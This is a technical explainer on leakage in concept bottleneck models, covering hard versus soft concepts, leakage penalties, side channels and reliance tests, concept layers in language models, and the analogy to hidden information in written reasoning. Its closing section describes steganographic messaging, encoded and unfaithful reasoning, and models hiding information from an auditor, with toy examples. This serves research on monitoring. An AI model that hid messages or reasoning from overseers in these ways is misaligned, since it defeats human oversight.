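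However, the comparison favors hard models in other ways. The soft models had linear label predictors, while the hard ones had a two-layer network. The ordinary hard model also got all the concepts right more often than the independent soft one, 68.0% against 48.1%. Leakage can't explain this gap, because both concept predictors were trained on the concepts alone. The gap is probably due to the hard model training for 150 passes through the data and the soft one for 60. On a second task, predicting a hospital early-warning score from 22 concepts such as "severe fever", both types trained for 20 passes and both got all the concepts right 38.7% of the time.

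The autoregressive model's two bird scores are also suspiciously close. Every bird of a species has the same concept labels, so learning which concepts occur together amounts to learning the species profiles. That makes 81.4% weak evidence that the model recognises wings and beaks. On the hospital task, where patients with the same score can have different concepts, concept accuracy rose only from 38.7% to 41.0%.

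The autoregressive model also takes longer to train. On the bird data, each pass took 83 seconds instead of 51, and the model needed 200 passes instead of 150, so training took about 4.6 hours instead of 2.1. On the hospital data, where the rest of the network is small, each pass took more than six times as long. Havasi and colleagues call these timings approximate.

Park's latent class model captures the links between concepts without ordering them. It assumes a fixed number of typical concept combinations, such as "dressed up" for photographs of faces, and treats the concepts as independent within each. Suppose a dressed-up person wears earrings with probability 0.8 and a necklace with probability 0.8, anyone else wears each with probability 0.2, and the two types are equally likely. When an expert confirms the earrings, the probability of "dressed up" rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and that of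 a necklace from 0.5 to 0.68. Each correction requires one multiplication per combination and no sampling. On the birds, this model identified the species correctly 72.4% of the time, against 67.3% for an ordinary hard model and 67.5% for a soft one. Park's ordinary models are much less accurate than those of Havasi and colleagues, so the type of concept matters less here than other details of training.

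### Can an honest zero or one leak?

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* states that hard models can't leak "by definition", if "hard" means independently trained with binary concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues concluded otherwise from an experiment with random, meaningless concepts. In that experiment, they also used a label predictor to determine parity from the concepts' true binary values.

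| Random concepts | Accuracy with hard values |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% |
| 2 | 65.3% |
| 5 | 72.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% |
| 50 | 78.2% |
| 100 | 78.3% |

Mahinpei and colleagues concluded that hard concepts can encode more information than their designers intend, and that leakage may always be a problem. But the hard values in this experiment were the concepts' true labels, not a model's predictions, so there was exactly zero leakage in the sense of information that the true label doesn't contain. The disagreement is partly about what "leakage" means. *Leakage and Interpretability* compares a score with its label, while Mahinpei and colleagues compare the whole layer with what a person would expect it to convey.

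The result still shows that a long list of related concepts can restore the exact quantity that rounding removes from each one. Each random concept roughly measures whether the amount of ink exceeds a threshold, so a hundred of them work like the marks on a ruler and together measure the ink quite precisely. The same could happen with sensible concepts, such as "wingspan over 20 cm", "over 21 cm" and so on. Someone who could read every concept correctly might still not notice what information the label predictor was getting from the pattern.

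The claim that hard models can't leak also fails under its own definition if the concept predictor is poor. Suppose half of a set of knees have severe arthritis, and 90% of the severe knees and 10% of the mild ones have a bone spur. The concept predictor can't detect spurs, but it can detect a scanner mark that appears on every severe X-ray and no mild one. Trained only on the spur labels, it will report a spur whenever it finds the mark and be right 90% of the time. The true spur label contains 0.53 bits of information about severity, while the rounded prediction contains the full bit, so the CTL is 0.47. A label predictor trained on true spurs will answer "severe" whenever it receives a 1. The combined model will grade every knee correctly, and correcting all its spur predictions will lower its accuracy to 90%.

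This model leaks even though its training didn't reward leakage and its score has only two values. Parisini and colleagues exclude such cases by studying only concept predictors that can learn their concepts. When predictions are accurate, a rounded score can leak almost nothing. Hard concepts and independent training therefore rule out codes and leaks through exact values, but a verifier still has to check that the concept predictor is accurate, including on images where the concept and the label don't occur together.

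### Hierarchical concepts chosen by class

In *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) accept that hard concepts can leak and attribute the leakage to irrelevant concepts. For each class, they ask GPT-4 for five visible parts, such as "beak", and six descriptions of each part, such as "pointed". Each described part is a concept, and a fixed table of zeros and ones records which concepts belong to which class. For each training image, they select the two best-matching descriptions of each part from its own class's list, which gives ten positive concept labels. The model predicts the class whose concept probabilities have the highest sum, so it has no trained label predictor.

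The method loses almost no accuracy. It identified 86.0% of the birds, against 86.4% for a model using raw image features. On CIFAR-100's small photographs it scored 70.1%, the same as the raw-feature model. Sun and colleagues argue that the fixed table eliminates leakage because only concepts that differ between two classes can affect the choice between them.

That argument assumes that each score represents its concept, which is what a leakage test has to establish. The model predicts by adding up probabilities, so the concepts it uses aren't hard. The training labels also depend on the class. If "pointed beak" isn't on a species' list, every bird of that species is labelled as lacking one. A second loss directly rewards the right class total. A network could do well on both losses by recognising the class and raising the scores of the concepts on that class's list.

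Sun and colleagues test for leakage by removing the most important concepts and measuring how fast accuracy falls, reasoning that a leaky model can still use the remaining ones. On a flower dataset, a linear model with random "concepts" kept about 90% accuracy after losing the most important tenth of them, while their own model declined fastest. But a model that gives each class its own small set of units will fail quickly when it loses those units, whether they represent a concept such as beaks or just the class itself.

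### Penalising extra information

Another approach keeps real-valued scores but makes extra information costly. Almudévar and colleagues add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each concept unit, and give the unit a fixed target t of 3 when its concept is present and −3 when it is absent. If z is the unit's value before the noise, the penalty for each concept is

½(z − t)².

Two birds with black wings should then produce the same value, apart from noise. The penalty is an upper bound on I(Z;X|C), the information that the unit holds about the image beyond its concept. A weight γ sets the strength of the penalty relative to the label loss. Corrections also become simpler, since an expert who reports a black wing sets the unit to 3, the value it was trained to produce for black wings.

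This removes a loophole in the ordinary concept loss. In the earlier fur-and-tail example, a model could always lower its total loss by making the gap between two scores small enough and then amplifying it with large weights. Here, large weights also amplify the noise. The penalty is at least as large as the amount of information leaked, measured in the same units, and leaking can't lower the label loss by more than that amount. So in principle, leaking no longer lowers the total loss once γ exceeds 1, whereas no finite λ guarantees this. This assumes that training finds the best solution and that the image shows every concept clearly.

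Almudévar and colleagues tested the method with some concepts deliberately left out. In two sets of artificial images, MPI3D and 3dshapes, the task is to name an object's shape. The missing concepts include the object's horizontal position or the colours of the floor and wall. For the birds, they kept 12 groups of attributes and left out 15. "Leaked" is how much the model's units reduce uncertainty about a missing concept for someone who already knows all the listed concepts, given as an average share of that uncertainty.

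| Model | MPI3D: leaked | MPI3D: accuracy | 3dshapes: leaked | 3dshapes: accuracy | Birds: leaked | Birds: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard soft | 28.1% | 99.9% | 18.1% | 100.0% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Autoregressive | 28.2% | 24.2% | 18.4% | 29.7% | 3.9% | 75.5% |
| Penalty, low γ | 10.7% | 92.7% | 2.5% | 100.0% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Penalty, medium γ | 6.7% | 46.0% | 0.2% | 32.2% | 2.8% | 77.4% |
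| Penalty, high γ | 0.0% | 24.9% | 0.0% | 30.1% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

The autoregressive model appears to leak as much as the standard one because the test measures its units before they become zeros and ones. The model's accuracy shows that very little of the leaked information reaches the label predictor. With a high γ, the penalty lowers accuracy to about the same level, which suggests that both methods have reached the highest accuracy the listed concepts allow.

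The 3dshapes result for a low γ suggests that the measure can miss leakage. Measured leakage fell from 18.1% to 2.5%, but the model still named every shape correctly, even though the concepts alone support only about 30% accuracy. Its units must still have carried most of what the label predictor needed. They could have encoded the shape itself while revealing little about the colour of the floor or wall, which is what the test measured. On the bird dataset, even the strongest penalty left more than half of the measured leakage, and on CIFAR-10 it reduced measured leakage only from 18.5% to 17.6%.

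*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* penalises all the information the concept layer holds about the image, including information about the concepts themselves. Other terms in the objective reward the layer for holding information about the label and for keeping the concepts predictable from the network's earlier features. The experiments use a penalty weight of 0.5. As written, the objective still rewards leakage, because an extra bit of information about the label adds one point and the penalty subtracts only half a point. It discourages only information that doesn't help to predict the label, which is the less worrying kind.

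The reported gains are nevertheless fairly consistent. On the bird data, both versions of the penalty raised the accuracy of a soft joint model from 70.8% to about 72.7%, and that of an independently trained hard model from 64.4% to about 69%. The penalty reduced leakage by a smaller proportion when there was more of it. The soft model's Oracle Impurity Score fell from 4.7 to 2.0 with the full concept list, but only from 16.3 to 13.2 without the most predictive half of the concepts.

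It is also unclear why the penalty helps. The penalty is supposed to reduce the information held in the concept layer overall, but the paper finds that the penalised models' concept layers held more information about the image than those of ordinary models. It suggests that ordinary models compress too much and lose useful features. If so, the improvement doesn't come from holding less information overall.

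### What an incomplete list costs

Parisini and colleagues removed a substantial share of the concepts from several datasets to measure how much an incomplete list limits accuracy. The accuracy of a label predictor trained on the true concepts fell from 100% to 83.6% on the birds, 74.9% on dSprites and 65.5% on 3dshapes, and from 99.9% to 84.0% on photographs of skin lesions. But concept embedding models kept essentially the same accuracy on the birds with up to 90% of the concepts removed, which is possible only if they use information beyond the remaining concepts.

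The accuracy lost by preventing leakage therefore depends much more on the concept list than on the method. In Almudévar and colleagues' experiments, autoregressive hard concepts lowered accuracy by 2 percentage points on the birds and about 76 on MPI3D, compared with the standard soft model, and the strongest penalty lowered it by 4 and 75. A weaker penalty lowers accuracy less because it lets more information through. A test of the other penalty replaced 64 of the 112 bird concepts with noise and averaged accuracy over successive corrections. With the proper concepts, the penalised soft models averaged about 65% and the ordinary one 54%. With the noisy list, they averaged about 30% and the ordinary one 32%, so their advantage disappeared. Sun and colleagues' method loses almost no accuracy, but they generate a new concept list for each set of classes and don't remove concepts before training.

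Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. If the input contains signs of spread, a soft model may encode them in its score for tumour grade. A hard model that doesn't leak will recommend the wrong treatment more often, but the reasons it gives will be the ones it used.

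They advise developers to first train several label predictors on the true concepts. If even a flexible predictor isn't accurate enough, and no further concept labels are available, they conclude that the task doesn't suit a concept-based model. Havasi and colleagues instead propose keeping the named concepts hard and sending the missing information through a side channel.

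## How can reliance on a side channel be tested?

When the concept list is incomplete, training tends to push the missing information into the concept scores. Havasi and colleagues prefer to put it in a side channel, a set of units reserved for it, than to have it mixed into the score for "fur". The side channel lets information bypass the named concepts, which the bottleneck was meant to prevent, but developers then know where that information is. They can test how much the model relies on it by disconnecting the side channel, leaving every concept score as it was, and counting how many answers change. This isn't possible when the extra information is inside a concept score.

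### Switching the channel off

Havasi and colleagues added unlabelled binary units, z, to their hard autoregressive model. They used 20 units for the hospital early-warning task and 100 for the bird task, because adding more brought no significant improvement. They trained these units only to help predict the label.

To switch off the side channel, we average the label predictor's output over the values that the channel, z, usually takes for a given set of concepts. Setting z to zero would not switch the channel off properly, because the label predictor has learned to treat a zero as information. Searching the whole dataset for matching examples at every prediction would be slow, so Havasi and colleagues train a small network to estimate z from the concepts alone. When these estimates replace the real z, the input can affect the label only through the named concepts. The same model can therefore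 run with the channel on when accuracy matters most and off when someone needs the concepts to account for the whole answer.

Havasi and colleagues tested reliance on the side channel by training models on only some of the concept groups, then comparing their accuracy with the channel on and off. With the channel on, the models were about as accurate as a leaky soft model trained on the same concepts. With it off, they were about as accurate as a hard model that never had a side channel. Havasi and colleagues conclude that the channel captures precisely the information that the soft model leaks. The matching accuracies do show that switching the channel off works as intended, but they can't quite establish that the information is the same, since two models can be right equally often for different reasons.

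In these experiments, models with a side channel still responded to corrections, although Koh and colleagues had worried that such a model might encode the label in the side channel and stop responding. On the hospital data, corrections worked as well in models trained on part of the concept list as in a model trained on all of it. On the bird data, they worked less well when the model had only one or two groups of concepts, but the gap soon closed as the list grew.

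A model that responds well to corrections is useful to a doctor who wants to correct it, but we can learn little from that response about how much the model uses the side channel. Debot and Marra point out that a model can rely heavily on its concepts, respond well to corrections, and still draw a great deal of information from the side channel.

### Complete concepts and unused channels

The completeness score of Havasi and colleagues measures how much of the available information about the label the concepts contain:

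C = I(y;c) / I(y;c,x).

The completeness score C is the information the true concepts carry about the label, divided by the information the concepts and the input carry together. In the two-coin task with the first coin as the only concept, C is 0.31/0.81, or about 0.38. For a real model, C can be estimated by comparing how well the model predicts the label when the side-channel variable z comes from the concepts and when it comes from the input. If the small network that estimates z from the concepts is inaccurate, the concepts will look less complete than they are.

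On both datasets the score rose towards 1 as they added concept groups. On the bird dataset it reached 1 while the accuracy obtained from the true concepts was still rising. Their explanation is that some labels describe things the photograph doesn't show, such as the colour of a hidden belly. Adding that concept helps to identify the species, but it can't reduce what the photograph adds, which was already nothing. A score of 1 therefore means that the input adds nothing to the concepts, which may still be insufficient to determine the label.

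C is a poor measure of how much a model relies on its side channel, although Havasi and colleagues also suggest using it for this purpose. Debot and Marra describe a linear label predictor whose only nonzero weight is on one side-channel unit. If the concepts contain everything relevant to the label, C is 1, even though the model's answer comes entirely from a unit that nobody can interpret.

Another of their examples has a side channel that produces a logic rule for each input, which the model then applies to its concepts. If all five concepts are present, the rule might be "true if all five are present", "true if the first is present", or just "true", and the answer would be the same. The last rule doesn't use the concepts. A person can read the rule but can't see why the network produced it.

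### Counting the answers that change

Debot and Marra measure reliance by running the model twice on each input. In default mode, the side channel works normally. In bottleneck mode, they replace the side channel's contents with something that doesn't depend on the input, such as their average over the training data. The Sidechannel Independence Score, or SIS, is the share of inputs that get the same answer both times.

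Suppose the side channel in the coin task carries the second coin. The default answers are then always right. In bottleneck mode, the model can't distinguish two heads from heads followed by tails, so it gives both the same answer, which differs from the default answer for one of them. Each outcome makes up a quarter of all tosses, so a quarter of the answers change and the SIS is 75%.

The method works for a wide range of designs because Debot and Marra define the side channel broadly. In a concept embedding model, for example, they count only the probability as the concept and treat the "present" and "absent" vectors as the side channel. Bottleneck mode then gives every image the same two vectors for each concept, so the vectors no longer leak information about the particular image.

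A tester has only a sample of inputs, so the measured score will differ somewhat from the true one. Debot and Marra bound the difference with Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent inputs from the same source as future ones, the probability of an error of at least ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this to 5% and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln 40 / 2n).

For 1,000 inputs, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 4.3 percentage points at 95% confidence, so a measured score of 60% puts the true score between about 55.7% and 64.3%. The paper's example gives 58% to 62% for the same case, which is too narrow. A margin of two points would require about 4,600 inputs. The usual normal approximation gives a tighter margin than Hoeffding's inequality, but it is still about three points for 1,000 inputs.

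These tests do not cover inputs from a different source. A model might hardly use its side channel on ordinary photographs but depend on it for noisy ones.

A high SIS can also mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose that 5% of patients have a disease and that a model diagnoses every patient correctly using only its side channel. In bottleneck mode, it gives every patient a 5% chance of having the disease and always answers "no". The two modes agree for 95% of patients, so the SIS is 95%, even though the concepts contributed nothing. The modes never agree for patients who have the disease, so a verifier should also ask for the agreement rate within that group.

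Debot and Marra are aware of the general problem. In one of their tasks, each input has many possible answers but only one correct one, so they count two predictions as the same only if every output matches.

### Models that use a channel they don't need

The experiments use two datasets. CelebA has about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, and the model has to predict "male", "young" and "attractive" from other attributes, which don't determine the answers. In MNIST-Addition, the model has to predict the sum of two handwritten digits. The concepts are the digits, so a model that reads both correctly needs no other information to find the sum.

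Debot and Marra tested five kinds of model. Those trained only for accuracy had low scores, even on the addition task and even when the label predictor was a neural network that could easily have learned to add. When a model can reach the right answer in two ways, training only for accuracy does not favor the readable one.

Some of the low scores may be exaggerated, however. When the side channel is a vector, bottleneck mode in these models uses the average of the training vectors. That average may not resemble any vector the label predictor has received, so an answer could change because the average is unfamiliar. Replacing each vector with one from another randomly chosen image would be a fairer test in that respect.

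The remedy they propose is to train the model on the comparison itself:

total loss = label loss + α × concept loss + β × difference between the two modes.

The last term measures the difference between the two predictions, and β sets how strongly to penalize it. The model also learns a fixed replacement for the side channel instead of using an average. On the addition task, models with flexible label predictors then became accurate while barely using the side channel. On CelebA, where the concepts are insufficient, a larger β reduced both reliance on the side channel and accuracy, so the developer has to choose how much accuracy to give up for less reliance.

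The penalty can reduce accuracy only slightly. One linear model on CelebA had an accuracy of 84.94% without it and 84.75% with it. Many of that model's largest weights for "young" belonged to side-channel units before the penalty was added, but with the penalty the largest belonged to concepts such as grey hair. Weights alone can mislead, but here they agree with the change in SIS. The penalty also made the models respond better to corrections.

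Two older methods of encouraging models to use their concepts were less effective. One sets the side channel to zero for random batches during training, and the other trains a separate part of the label predictor on the concepts alone. Both train the model to do well without the side channel but don't penalise it for using the channel when it is available.

The penalty trains on the quantity that the test measures, but this undermines the test less than training on corrections does. If the two modes really agree on almost every input, a developer can run the model permanently in bottleneck mode and lose almost nothing. The side channel then carries no information about the input, so nobody has to trust the score.

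### When no concept is missing

A model may need its side channel even when its concept list is complete. Debot and Marra illustrate this with the earlier XOR task, in which the label is true when exactly one of two concepts is present. Without a side channel, a jointly trained model with a linear label predictor could solve the task only by distorting its concept scores. With one, it can keep those scores undistorted and use the side channel to compute two useful combinations of the concepts.

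| First concept | Second concept | z₁: first only | z₂: second only | z₁ + z₂ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | False |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | True |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | True |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | False |

The label predictor can determine the label by checking whether z₁ + z₂ is above 0.5, without using the concepts. If the four rows are equally common, each unit averages 0.25, so the sum is the same for every input in bottleneck mode. The predictor therefore always returns the same answer, and the SIS is 50%.

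Different weights could do better, but no linear model that is always right in default mode can score above 75% with the side channel fixed. Such a model is then a linear rule on two concepts, which can get at most three of the four rows right.

The completeness score is 1 here because the two concepts determine the label. The model would also stay perfectly accurate if someone switched off the channel by Havasi and colleagues' method, since a small network can work out z₁ and z₂ from the concepts. Both this method and Debot and Marra's ensure that the input acts only through the concepts. But Havasi and colleagues' method leaves an opaque network between the concepts and the label, while Debot and Marra's preserves a readable rule but fails on XOR.

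The same thing happened on the addition task. Models with linear label predictors were accurate only when they depended on the side channel. A model that chooses among learned logic rules should have been able to avoid this tradeoff, but it failed to learn suitable rules. When Debot and Marra supplied rules from a decision tree trained on the true concepts, the model became nearly perfect in both accuracy and independence from the side channel. So a simple label predictor can make a model less transparent overall, by pushing part of the reasoning into units that nobody can interpret. A developer who finds a low SIS should try a more flexible predictor before blaming the concept list.

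### Leakage inside the concepts

The test replaces the contents of the side channel and leaves the concept scores unchanged. A model with no side channel therefore has an SIS of 100%, however much its concept scores leak.

Debot and Marra acknowledge in a footnote that their account assumes measures against leakage. In their experiments, they guard against it by rounding every concept to 0 or 1 and preventing the label loss from changing the concept predictor.

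Without those precautions, the penalty could make leakage worse. Suppose that in the coin task the second coin is in the side channel and the SIS is 75%. If the concept score is soft and both parts train together, the network can lower the penalty by encoding the second coin in the score for the first, as in the earlier coin examples. The model then gives the same answers without using the side channel, so the SIS rises to 100%, but the information about the second coin has moved from a channel labelled "unknown" to a score labelled "first coin". Nobody appears to have tested how often training does this, but the penalty encourages it, so a verifier should check the concept scores for leakage before relying on a high SIS.

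The tester also has to know where the side channel is. Replacing the image encoding in the energy-based model from the robot benchmark would show how much the label depends on it, but the tester would first have to recognise the encoding as a side channel.

### Attempts to separate the two

Before researchers measured reliance on the side channel directly, they tried to keep concept information out of it. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of doing this. The first whitens the concepts and the side channel together, so that no unit correlates with another. The second penalises correlations between the concepts and the side channel. The third penalises an estimate of their mutual information, which also captures non-linear dependence.

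They then tested the models with true concepts, concepts from another randomly chosen image, or random side-channel contents. The table shows accuracy in each case, leaving out the correlation penalty. In the CIFAR-100 task, the concepts are 20 broad groups of five classes each.

| Data and side channel | Unchanged | True concepts | Another image's concepts | Random side channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
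| Birds, none | 75% | 99% | 2% | – |
| Birds, unconstrained | 79% | 93% | 75% | 4% |
| Birds, whitened | 79% | 96% | 60% | 22% |
| Birds, mutual information penalty | 76% | 96% | 19% | 44% |
| Knee X-rays, unconstrained | 72% | 78% | 67% | 46% |
| Knee X-rays, mutual information penalty | 67% | 94% | 40% | 66% |
| CIFAR-100, unconstrained | 60% | 72% | 59% | 2% |
| CIFAR-100, mutual information penalty | 60% | 83% | 8% | 11% |

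The model in the second row still named three quarters of the birds correctly when it received the concepts of a different bird. Correcting its concepts had raised its accuracy from 79% to 93%, so corrections alone would have suggested that it relies on them. The models trained with whitening and with the mutual information penalty both reach 96% with corrected concepts, but wrong concepts left one at 60% and the other at 19%. Zabounidis and colleagues conclude that correcting concepts is not a sufficient test, and these results support that conclusion. Supplying wrong concepts takes no more work than supplying right ones.

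On the knee X-rays, the penalised model came close to the ideal for a nearly complete concept list, since random side-channel contents lowered its accuracy by only one point. Separation didn't help much with the original, noisy bird labels, which the researchers had not cleaned by majority vote. The model with the mutual information penalty still got 54% right when given another bird's concepts. Forcing a model to use concepts that carry little reliable information is little improvement anyway.

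On CIFAR-100, separation has limits even when it works. The concepts identify an image's broad group, which supplies about 65% of the information needed to name its class. Each group contains five classes, so the concepts alone allow only 20% accuracy. The penalised model seems to use its side channel to choose among those five, as it should, but it still depends on the channel, and its accuracy falls to 11% without it.

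Debot and Marra argue that separation is neither sufficient nor necessary for an answer to depend only on concepts. In the coin example, a side channel that holds only the second coin is perfectly separated from the concept, because the second coin shares no information with the first, but the label still depends on the second coin. Separation is also unnecessary, because a side channel full of duplicated concepts does no harm if the label predictor ignores it.

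Recent work makes use of the connection between the concepts and the side channel. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) call an unconstrained side channel inscrutable and prone to leakage, and object that its contents stay the same when an expert corrects a related concept. Their model predicts a joint normal distribution over the raw scores of the concepts and the side channel's unlabelled units, including how the scores vary together. Suppose a concept and an unlabelled unit both have an expected score of −1 and a variance of 1, with a covariance of 0.6. If an expert's correction raises the concept's score to 2, the unit's expected score rises by 0.6 × 3, from −1 to 0.8, and its chance of being switched on rises from about 0.3 to about 0.7.

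This could prevent some of the harmful corrections described earlier, in which an outdated side channel counteracted the expert's change. Marcou and colleagues report that their design is more accurate than competing designs when the concept list is incomplete, and that corrections still work. But part of each correction now reaches the answer through unnamed units, so a good response to corrections is even weaker evidence that the named concepts produced the answer.

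### Language models with a concept layer

Several groups have now built the same structure into language models, with a concept layer near the output and a path of unlabelled units beside it. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) does so with the open model Llama3-8B. The resulting model's accuracy at detecting concepts is less than one percentage point below that of a version of Llama3-8B fine-tuned only to classify them. The paper also tests steering, by turning up a concept's unit and checking whether the generated text changes accordingly. Steering worked well when adversarial training was used to remove concept information from the unlabelled units, but did little better than random generation without that training. If the unlabelled units already carry the concept, changing the labelled unit may not affect the text.

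Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable language models, has worked at the largest scale. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes a module that takes the model's internal state h for each word or word fragment and rebuilds it from two parts. One part, k̂, adds up vectors for labelled concepts, each weighted by how active the concept is. The other, û, does the same for a larger set of "unknown" concepts, which the model finds on its own. The output layer receives only the sum, k̂ + û, so its score for every possible next word divides exactly into contributions from individual concepts.

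Training fits û to whatever part of h the labelled concepts don't explain, and nobody has given its units a meaning in advance. û is therefore a side channel by Debot and Marra's standard, and Ismail and colleagues overstate its interpretability when they describe this design as forcing every prediction through human-understandable concepts. People may later recognise some of û's units as sensible topics, but that takes separate evidence for each unit.

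Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) has about 33,000 labelled concepts, about 100,000 discovered ones, and a third path for everything else. Guide Labs reports that over 84% of the contribution to each output comes from the concept module, and that removing the third path has only a small effect on several benchmarks.

The 84% covers labelled and discovered concepts together, so it doesn't tell a verifier how much comes from concepts that people defined. A share of the total is also different from a share of the decisions. Suppose two words compete to come next:

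| Candidate word | From concepts | From the leftover path | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8.4 | 1.4 | 9.8 |
| Second | 8.2 | 1.8 | 10.0 |

The concepts supply 84% of the combined score, but they rank the first word higher, while the full model ranks the second higher. Removing the leftover path is a better test because it would expose this difference. A benchmark average can still hide changes that cancel out, when some answers become right and others become wrong. An SIS would show these changes because it is computed answer by answer.

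A later report on the design, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), defines the leftover part as ε = h − k̂ − û. The output layer receives k̂ + û + ε, which equals h, so with this path in place the concept layer doesn't restrict what reaches the output. It only divides the internal state into named and unnamed parts. The architecture doesn't guarantee how much each part matters, so that has to be measured.

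The report also gives results for a model trained without ε, the leftover path. Its loss was worse throughout training than that of the model with the path. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how a passage continues, its accuracy levelled off at about 0.31, compared with 0.36 for the model with the path. Guessing among the four options would give 0.25, so removing the path eliminated nearly half of the model's advantage over chance, and the developers kept the path.

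This is hard to reconcile with the small effect of removing the leftover path from Steerling-8B, unless the path matters more during training than afterwards. Removing the path tests whether a finished model can work without it, whereas training a model without the path tests whether it can learn as well.

Neither test examines the labelled concepts. Their activations are real numbers between 0 and 1, and Ismail and colleagues trained them jointly with the rest of the model to predict text. Small image models leak under these conditions. It is not known whether Steerling-8B's labelled concepts also leak, and applying the rounding test described earlier to their activations alone would be an easy first check.

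## How is a leaky concept layer like hidden messages in written reasoning?

Most language models have no concept layer to test for leakage, but an overseer can read their written reasoning, the text they produce before answering. That text can also carry information its words don't express, and some findings about leaky concept scores apply to it.

### A sender, a receiver and a reader

Research on hidden messages usually starts from three parties. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) describes a sender who writes a message, a receiver who acts on it, and an auditor who reads it on the way. In a concept bottleneck model, the concept predictor is the sender, the label predictor is the receiver, and the verifier is the auditor. A language model is both sender and receiver, since it computes each new word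 from the words it has already written. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers resembles joint training because it reinforces any text that led to a correct answer, whatever the words mean to a reader.

Both channels can also carry more information than their stated meaning requires. A soft concept score can take far more values than the two a yes-or-no label needs. Text has spare capacity because the same meaning can be worded in different ways. Choosing between "big" and "large" can carry one bit, so eight such choices could identify any of the 200 bird species.

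The closest text version of a jointly trained bottleneck is the natural language autoencoder, which was built to make a language model's internal state readable (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). One model turns a vector of the state into a short text, and a second model turns the text back into a vector. Training rewards the pair for reproducing the original vector, and that reward does not require the text to be true or even readable. The text stays readable because both models start from a pretrained language model and are first trained on ordinary summaries, and because a penalty limits how far the first model can drift. In early runs without this initial training, some texts became gibberish even as the reconstruction improved.

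*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests how much reconstruction depends on the text being true. It compares two autoencoders built on a small open model, one starting from sensible summaries and the other from deliberately false ones. On a scale where 0 means always guessing the average vector and 1 means perfect reconstruction, they scored 0.70 and 0.68. Yet a grading model judged only 7.6% of the first one's claims plausible, and 0.7% of the second's. Training had lowered the first figure from 21%.

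This resembles the concept models that stayed accurate when their concepts lost their meaning, but hidden information may not be the whole explanation. Even the false texts usually quoted the final word of the passage correctly, and an autoencoder trained only on the paragraph about that word still scored 0.67. The false claims may also vary with the passage in regular ways that the second model learns to use. Larger models' claims are more often true. In the autoencoder that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained on Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a passage's theme were plausible, but only 24% of claims about its details were.

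### Five kinds of hidden content

Several different things can go wrong with a text that is supposed to give a model's reasons.

| Kind | A harmless example |
|---|---|
| Leakage | A model writes notes on restaurants before recommending some of them. It writes "large menu" for those it will recommend and "big menu" for the rest, and its recommendations depend on that word. |
| Unfaithful reasoning | A puzzle comes with its answer attached. The model copies the answer, but first writes out a full derivation. |
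| Encoded reasoning | A model does a sum in plain view, but writes every digit as the name of a colour. |
| Steganographic messaging | A model knows that a party starts at noon. It writes a shopping list of nuts, oranges, onions and nectarines. |
| Steganographic reasoning | A model has to add 14, 9 and 6. It writes a recipe that simmers for 23 minutes and uses 29 beans, and then answers 29. |

Leakage is a property of the text, and means that the text contains information beyond its plain meaning. The term doesn't imply any purpose. The other four terms describe how the model uses the text or fails to use it.

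With unfaithful reasoning, the answer doesn't depend on the derivation, so deleting the derivation wouldn't change the answer. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, trained models to do this by adding the correct answer to each question. A strict concept bottleneck can't behave this way, because its label predictor receives only the concept scores. The energy-based model from the robot benchmark can, because its answer bypasses the concepts until someone corrects one.

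The shopping list conveys information the model had before it started writing. In the recipe, the model has to work out the 23, store it in the text and use it for the next addition. According to *NEST*, the model has to compute an intermediate result and fit it into a coherent answer to an unrelated question, both in a single pass through the network. Concept leakage is closer to the shopping list, because the concept predictor computes its whole output in one pass, without a chain of hidden steps.

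These terms aren't settled. Anwar and colleagues use "encoded" and "steganographic" reasoning interchangeably, while *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs* treats steganography as one type of encoded reasoning and puts unfamiliar shorthand in a separate category. The difference matters because an overseer will notice at once that the colours in the first example are a code, but has no reason to suspect a hidden message in the soup example.

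### Two bird models with nearly the same code

In an informal experiment, posted to an online AI safety forum as work in progress, a researcher used leaky bird models to study hidden text. The researcher trained concept bottleneck models on CUB without the usual majority vote, so a model couldn't get every concept label right by recognising the species. All the models started from the same image network, pretrained to classify ordinary photographs, but the layers that predict the 109 concepts and the species started from different random values in each model.

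| Training | Species right with predicted concepts | Species right with true concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | near 0% | 40% to 50% |
| Sequential | about 40% | about 30% |
| Joint | about 70% | about 15% |

The "true" values here are averages over the training labels, which are less noisy than the labels of a single photograph. Joint training's 70% is well above the result for any label predictor given true concepts, so the joint scores almost certainly contained a lot of other information. The fall to 15% is consistent with this, but sequential models also lost about ten points, so part of the fall may have occurred because the label predictor received unfamiliar values.

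Two joint models trained separately added the same extra information to their concept scores at about the same speed. The researcher had expected each model to store this information in its own arbitrary way, and planned to disrupt this by training the models separately and then starting to swap their scores, so that each label predictor received the other model's scores half the time. Accuracy was expected to collapse when the swapping began, but it barely changed. Even before the swapping, each label predictor could make good use of the other model's scores.

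The match wasn't perfect. When only one of the models was trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons, the other used its scores less well, though it still performed far better than a sequential model. Models with very different values of λ could use little of the extra information in each other's scores.

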